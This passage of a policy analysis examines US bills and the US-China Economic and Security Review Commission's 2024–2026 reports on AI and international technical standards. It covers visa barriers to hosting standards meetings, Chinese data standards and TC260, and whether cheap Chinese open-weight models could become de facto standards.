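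ITIF also warned that paying for meetings in the United States would achieve little while foreign experts struggled to get visas. Delegates from China, India and other countries often face long and unpredictable waits, so standards bodies meet in countries that are easier to enter. Experts who cannot attend also have a stronger case at home for writing separate national standards. According to ITIF, Chinese engineers wrote separate standards after US sanctions on Huawei disrupted joint work, and these standards put American products at a disadvantage. ITIF did not name the standards, so it is difficult to judge how much harm they did.

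Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also called visa limits "the biggest barrier" to holding standards meetings in the United States in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Markup* (2026), though she supported H.R. 9326 as a first step. Naomi Wilson had asked for faster visas on behalf of the technology industry in 2020. Neither S. 1269 nor H.R. 9326 as introduced mentions visas.

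For meetings that are open to Chinese experts anyway, slow US visas mostly hurt the Americans whom the bill would help. A delegate who is refused a visa stays on the committee, which can meet in Seoul or Geneva instead. The delegate attends there, and the Americans have to pay for flights. The government still has reasons to screen engineers from companies with ties to the Chinese state, and easier visas would help some of the delegations that worry Congress most.

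ITIF also made suggestions about what the government knows of standards work. In 2015, with permission from Congress, NIST stopped publishing figures on agencies' participation. It had never published which bodies their staff belonged to. Americans had stood for election to posts in 3GPP, the mobile standards partnership, without the government knowing or voting for them. Some officials could not have voted anyway, because they had missed earlier meetings. ITIF wanted agencies to name the bodies in which they take part. The briefing in the later bills would partly do this, as it would cover the main bodies and the agencies involved.

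ITIF wanted companies to keep doing the technical work, since they have far more expertise than officials. It thought the government should be more active in the ITU, however, because China and Russia had tried to sideline private companies there. It also proposed a tax credit for the cost of standards work, which by one estimate can reach $300,000 a year for a single engineer. At that cost, the average of $1 million a year that S. 1269 would provide could pay for about three engineers. Neither later bill includes a tax credit, possibly because it would have to go through the tax-writing committees.

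The later bills also omit a part of the 2024 proposal that ITIF especially liked. It would have had NIST identify where cooperation before formal drafting would help the United States. Governments and companies could use this stage to agree on terms and measurements, as they have done for nanotechnology and cloud computing. ITIF argued that influence comes from submitting good drafts early, and Exovera's analysts had found that China was often active at this stage. S. 1269 and H.R. 9326 instead call for identifying where meetings in the United States would increase participation. That is easier to determine, but by the time a large American delegation attends a late meeting, other countries may already have settled the basic design.

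Nobody in Congress seems to have answered ITIF directly. The House Science Committee came closest two years later, when it amended H.R. 9326.

### The July 2026 amendments

The committee considered the bill on 21 July 2026 and sent it to the full House by voice vote. According to the House Science Committee, members first adopted a substitute text from Webster with "conforming and technical changes", then four amendments from Democrats, all by voice vote. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina proposed two of the amendments, one to increase participation by American stakeholders and the other to protect sensitive information from improper release.

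Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon wrote the other two, which address small companies that a hosting grant would not reach. One requires NIST's briefing to assess what keeps small and medium-sized businesses, universities and nonprofits out of AI standards work, and to recommend remedies. The other has NIST consider whether grant applicants support better access to standards meetings, which could favour, for example, a host that lets people take part online. *USA Act Highlights Importance of U.S. Leadership in International Standards*, from the engineering society and standards developer ASME, also describes travel and long meetings as barriers for smaller organisations.

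These amendments could improve NIST's advice and its choice of hosts, but as the committee describes them, none provides money, travel grants or faster visas. In a sign of how difficult it is to add money, April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, withdrew an amendment the same day that would have authorized funding for a biotechnology measurement programme at NIST, which a separate bill would create.

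### An AI standards coalition of allies

A broader Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), would also involve allies. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in February 2026 with Blackburn and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. It includes a section on international coalitions to develop and align AI standards, an idea similar to the "Standards Alliance" that the Asia Society proposed in 2025. The coalitions could agree on positions before an ISO meeting, or they could write separate standards, which Wilson had warned might leave products incompatible.

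The bill would also write a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation at NIST into law. The centre would help companies and agencies develop voluntary tests for AI systems, and they could contribute these tests to standards bodies. It would work with allies to make test methods compatible across borders, but would gain no new enforcement powers. Unlike a hosting grant, this would put Americans to work on a standard's content before the committee meets.

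Unlike H.R. 9326, S. 3952 contains a restriction that would affect China. An organisation under the "ownership, control, or influence" of the government of a covered nation could not use any of the centre's resources. The bill takes its list of covered nations from a defence procurement law, which names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its definition of control depends on whether the foreign government could use its power to gain unauthorised access to classified information or disrupt a contract involving such information. That test makes sense for a defence contractor but is harder to apply to a Chinese AI company with no classified work, and NIST would have to draw up criteria for deciding such cases.

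The restriction covers access to the centre, not membership of an international coalition. It would not keep Chinese experts out of ISO either, so they could still help rewrite any test that the American delegation took from the centre to SC 42.

### What happens in January 2027

H.R. 9326 has advanced further than the other pending bills. AIP's *Utilize Standards for All (USA) Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's approval in July as the most recent action. To become law, the bill would have to pass, alone or as part of a larger bill, before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

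Any bill, including S. 1269, H.R. 4906 and S. 3952, that has not passed by the end of the current Congress lapses. Members can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and the committee's approval does not carry over. Warner and Blackburn had to start again even though S. 3849 won a unanimous vote in 2024. Section 10245 will remain law whatever happens to these bills, and NIST will still need money to pay for its grants.

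## Artificial intelligence and standards in the Commission's reports of 2024 to 2026

In 2020 the Commission asked Congress to consider a government committee on technical standards. Four years later, the first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the American project that built the first atomic bombs. The program's purpose would be to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as AI that matches or beats people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

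The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the federal system for defence orders, so that suppliers would fill those orders first.

Neither step involves technical standards, and the next three key recommendations deal with online imports, tax breaks and export controls. The AGI programme would still need some agreed tests to judge whether a system met the demanding definition of "every task", but the recommendation does not make anyone responsible for that judgement.

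All twelve commissioners voted for the report, which shows that the parties agreed but not that China is also racing to achieve AGI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI. A few weeks earlier, Luong (2026), one of the Commission's own analysts, had similarly written in *Two Loops* that China expects to win through wide adoption and constant improvement rather than a single breakthrough. Luong left open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of advanced chips.

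If they are right, the United States could build AGI first and still lose customers in factories, offices and foreign ministries to Chinese models. Standards matter more in the competition for customers than in the race to AGI, because customers need products that work together.

### Three mentions in 2025

The Commission made 28 recommendations in 2025, one of which, on advanced technology, is in a classified annex. Three of the public recommendations in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) touch on standards for new technologies.

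| Recommendation | On standards | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 9: biotechnology | Fund a Bio-Measurement Laboratory at NIST to develop and promote standards for biological measurements, materials and models, and "ensure U.S. standards are adopted globally" | Federal loans for biotechnology projects; government purchases of biobased products |
| 11: quantum computing | A remark that China has mobilised money and industry "to dominate quantum systems and standards" | Research funding, training, laboratories and a software institute |
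| 14: autonomous systems | The Commerce Department should "lead international standards development" | A White House task force and orders to ten departments on military robots, trade, security, retraining, investment and other matters |

Recommendation 14 comes closest to AI standards, because the Commission described robots and other autonomous systems as "the physical embodiment of artificial intelligence". But the Commerce Department's duty on standards takes up only four words in a recommendation of more than 300. It appears between an investigation of cheap Chinese robots and wider export controls, and the Commission named no standards body, project or budget. The department would also depend on private companies for most of the work. The same recommendation would have the Department of Homeland Security set mandatory cybersecurity standards, but those would be American rules.

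The biotechnology proposal is more concrete, because it would give NIST a laboratory with defined tasks. Other countries might want to adopt the laboratory's measurement methods if they are good. ANSI's *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025) includes the laboratory in its list of recommendations on standards. However, NIST cannot "ensure" worldwide adoption, since other countries have their own votes in ISO. The Commission had also criticised China in 2020 for getting its own national standards adopted abroad. Money is another obstacle, and in July 2026 a House member withdrew an amendment to authorize funding for a similar programme at NIST.

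The remark on quantum standards appears in the Commission's explanation, and none of the three actions it proposed mentions standards. The Commission gave no example of a quantum standard that China dominates. It "presumes" that China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its best work. That assumption may be sensible for defence planning, but it is not evidence of Chinese influence in a standards committee.

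The Commission's 2025 recommendations on AI concentrated on chips. It wanted advanced chips to contain tracking technology, and it wanted Chinese customers to be able to rent the most powerful chips through the cloud but not buy them. These measures would control access to computing power but do little to influence how AI products work together or how they are tested.

### Data and models in 2026

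The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. Chapter 7 covers how China collects and uses data, and chapter 8 covers the "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to models. Radio Free Asia counted 30 recommendations in *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Its summary is friendly to the Commission, which had asked Congress a year earlier to restore the broadcaster's full funding.

According to Radio Free Asia, the Commission considers Chinese open-weight models a possible risk to data and network security. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information. The Commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations before anyone uses such models for designated purposes, including critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. It also wants better disclosure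 of where models come from.

This is a security measure, but it would create work for standards writers, because assessors would need a common test for their results to be comparable. Without one, the same model could pass at a power company and fail at a hospital because the tests differed. The AI centre that S. 3952 would establish at NIST could develop such tests.

The Commission recommended requiring exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. It also proposed an "American Data Initiative" to coordinate how federal agencies manage their data and identify what they hold. Data brokers would need people's consent to sell their information and, even with consent, could not send sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary.

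### China's standards for data

The Commission's staff had covered data standards in more detail in an August issue brief, *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). In May 2024, 24 Chinese data exchanges, marketplaces for datasets, agreed to align their naming conventions, transaction procedures and security measures. In 2025 two government agencies called for standards on labelling text, images, video and audio for AI training. China also has an "AI-Ready" standard that grades datasets on whether developers can use them for training with little preparation and whether they measurably improve a model.

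These standards could save Chinese developers a lot of work. A company that buys hospital images from five sellers can train on them much sooner if all five label tumours in the same way. But the standards apply to a limited market so far. The staff estimated that official exchanges handled around 20% of Chinese data transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021.

The specifications would affect other countries if international bodies adopted them or if foreign companies bought Chinese datasets. China's policy makes such purchases less likely. Chen (2026) reported in *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* that Beijing has tightened its controls on sending data abroad, with limited exemptions for some companies.

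The brief's most specific example of international influence is in accounting. Since January 2024, Chinese companies have been able to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. American and international rules require companies to treat the cost of generating data as an expense. By December 2025, 136 companies listed in mainland China had recorded data assets worth 3.8 billion yuan, about $560 million at the brief's exchange rate, or an average of roughly $4 million each.

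In the Commission's press release, its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said of China, "Now it is taking those rules to international standard setters." The Commission's staff were more cautious in the brief. They wrote that China had presented its approach to the International Accounting Standards Board, which had recently added intangible assets to its work plan, and had offered to share its experience. They added that the plan does not appear to focus on data. A presentation to a board working on a broader topic is weak evidence of influence. Accounting rules also differ from technical standards because they govern what companies report and have no effect on whether two AI systems can exchange data.

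### The April hearing

The Commission held a hearing on data, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, on 30 April 2026. According to the August brief, the hearing examined how China collects foreign data, from personal information to government communications. Nigel Cory, a trade consultant, discussed standards in his evidence.

Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described how the Chinese committee TC260 turns the policies of China's internet regulator into detailed technical standards, which the regulator then enforces. Since 2023, TC260 has written standards on the security of generative AI, training data and data labelling. It also holds China's seat on SC 27, the ISO and IEC committee for cybersecurity and privacy. In its 2025 work plan, TC260 told members to use China's hosting of an SC 27 conference to "actively lead the development of international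 standards".

This connects AI, Chinese regulation and a formal standards body more directly than any of the 2025 recommendations. TC260 can bring SC 27 a text that Chinese companies already use, but other delegations don't have to accept it. A work plan shows only what the committee intends to do. Showing influence would require comparing TC260's texts with the standards that SC 27 later publishes.

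Cory gave more weight to developments outside such committees. According to Cory, governments and companies across Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America buy Chinese networks, cloud services and apps, and Chinese ways of governing data spread through "adoption, imitation, and the gravitational pull of market dominance". Cory also listed the World Data Organization among the trends to watch, calling it an "institutional inflection point" in a strategy that includes building international institutions.

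Cory conceded that public evidence cannot settle whether China expands abroad to collect data or gains access to it as a by-product. He treated the difference as less important than it looks, because Chinese law lets the state demand the data either way. That is a good reason to worry about privacy, but it is less useful for judging Chinese influence on standards, because a Chinese shopping app can have half the market in a country without forcing its competitors to change how their own apps work.

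Cory's eight recommendations reflect this wider concern. They include a clear American position in digital trade talks at the World Trade Organization, a "trusted cloud" initiative with allies and a shared store of data for training industrial robots. None of their headings mentions ISO or the ITU.

### Could Chinese open models become de facto standards?

Luong made the most direct link between AI and standards. *Two Loops*, the March 2026 staff paper, warns that American labs risk losing users and "the ability to set the technical standards and norms" for AI. The result would be a de facto standard, which spreads through use without a committee's approval.

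The argument is that developers everywhere build on Chinese models because Chinese labs publish their weights and charge little for access. Wide use would lead to improvements, which would attract more users. Eventually most tools and training courses would assume a Chinese model, and if the standards bodies in Geneva then issued a different specification, it would be too late to change what developers use.

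There is good evidence for the early steps. Luong reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 modified versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote in September that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as American companies that use Chinese models.

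The later steps are less certain, because a popular product sets a standard only if others have to make their work compatible with it. Luong described two techniques that Chinese labs helped make standard in leading models. Mixture-of-experts designs save computing power by using only part of a model at a time, and chain-of-thought reasoning has the model work through intermediate steps before answering. But DeepSeek popularised mixture-of-experts in open models and did not introduce it. American labs can use both techniques without adopting a Chinese product, so this influence on research gives China little control over anyone.

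The work of switching models could lock a customer in. Suppose an insurer downloads Qwen and trains it further on 50,000 old claims. To switch, it would have to repeat the training on another model, rewrite some instructions and check the results again. That could take weeks, or longer if a regulator has to approve the new system. But the insurer still owns the claims, which are the hardest part to replace, and most of the surrounding software can stay as it is if the new model accepts requests in the same format.

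Many customers may stay with Chinese models simply because they are cheap. At the prices Luong gave for early 2026, a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) cost $1.20 with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on an index of capability. A company using ten billion tokens a month would pay $12,000 for Kimi and $48,100 for GPT-5.2. A company that chose Kimi for its price would have reason to switch if an American lab offered an equally good model for $1 per million tokens.

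The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party are more pessimistic. In a joint report in November, their chairmen compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

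The comparison fits how the products spread better than it fits the cost of removing them. A phone company has to send crews to its masts and buy new equipment, whereas a company can delete a model's weights in minutes, though it still has to pay for retraining and testing. Finding the models may be harder. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of their use is difficult to track, and a company could buy software without knowing that it contains a Chinese model. Better disclosure, which the Commission also wants, would help with this problem more than any change in voting at ISO.

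Switching could become harder if Chinese labs stop publishing the weights of new models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's strategy of giving models away has entered a "monetization phase". If a lab stopped publishing weights, customers could keep the copies they already had, but those copies would fall behind, and anyone who wanted the latest version would have to use the lab's paid service. They would then depend on its prices and terms, as customers of closed American models already do.

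The other is a package of chips, software and models. A government that buys a data centre full of Chinese chips, with software written for them, cannot switch suppliers just by downloading another model. It may have to replace the hardware or pay programmers to adapt everything that runs on it. This resembles the railway in Indonesia, where Chinese specifications came with the construction contract. Chan's description of a "full-stack" Chinese approach and the subject of the Commission's chapter 8 both point to this possibility. Such a package is a stronger basis for the de facto standards argument than downloads from Hugging Face.

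According to Luong's paper, cheap models help Chinese factories adopt AI, the factories produce data, and developers use the data to improve their models. This could give China a lasting lead in industrial robots. The feedback loop is weaker abroad, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers does not have to send data back to the developer. Inside China, the loop may produce better products without giving China any say over foreign specifications.

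Formal standards would keep some influence even if Chinese models became dominant. A bank could follow ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, whether it used a Chinese or an American model. A regulator could require a particular safety test regardless of which model a company chose.

### Compete or cooperate?

Hedlin wants safer open-weight models to be a US national priority, so that the United States does not leave such models to China. The House chairmen also called for an American alternative. An alternative would address the main reason companies choose Chinese models, which the laws and bills on standards meetings, such as the USA Act, do not. It would also be expensive, because a lab must pay to train a model that it then gives away.

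Others would keep China inside the international standards system, as Naomi Wilson recommended to the Commission in 2020. The case for shared tests has become stronger as Chinese models have spread. An American company that uses a Chinese model benefits from a safety test that the Chinese developer also recognises and has tried to pass before release. The SC 42 project on the risks of generative AI, whose proposed leader is from Alibaba, follows roughly this approach.

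The obvious risk is that a developer helps write a test its own models will pass easily. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and a test that Alibaba helped write might miss the same differences. But experts from other countries can see and change a draft in SC 42, and governments can run further tests. An American lab can still compete with Qwen on price while its engineers work with Alibaba's on measuring models' errors.

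### Is the Commission a neutral source?

Chinese critics see the Commission as a party to the dispute. Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article from a Shanghai news site, called the Commission hawkish and accused it of hyping the threat in its August data brief. The article also quoted Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology. He said Beijing regards the Commission as a policy participant, not a neutral fact-finding body, because its reports have recommended closer scrutiny of Chinese technology, supply chains and scientific cooperation.

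Simon was explaining why a delegation led by Kuiken struggled to get meetings in July 2026, on the Commission's first visit to China in seven years. Executives of Chinese technology companies would take a risk by speaking frankly to commissioners, and Beijing would gain little from it. The Commission's evidence is weaker if Chinese engineers won't talk to it, because its staff then have to rely more on official plans, which tend to exaggerate how well the state controls events.

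The Commission describes itself as bipartisan, and the unanimous vote in 2024 supports that. But Simon's point was about the United States and China, and the Commission could hardly claim to be neutral between them, because Congress created it to look for risks to American security.

The Commission's staff have accurately reported several facts that weaken its case. They wrote that the accounting board's plan does not appear to focus on data, that private Chinese firms hesitate to join the state's data markets, and that China may have chosen open models out of necessity. The commissioners tend to leave out such qualifications in their public statements and recommendations, so the staff papers are the better guide to how much influence China has.
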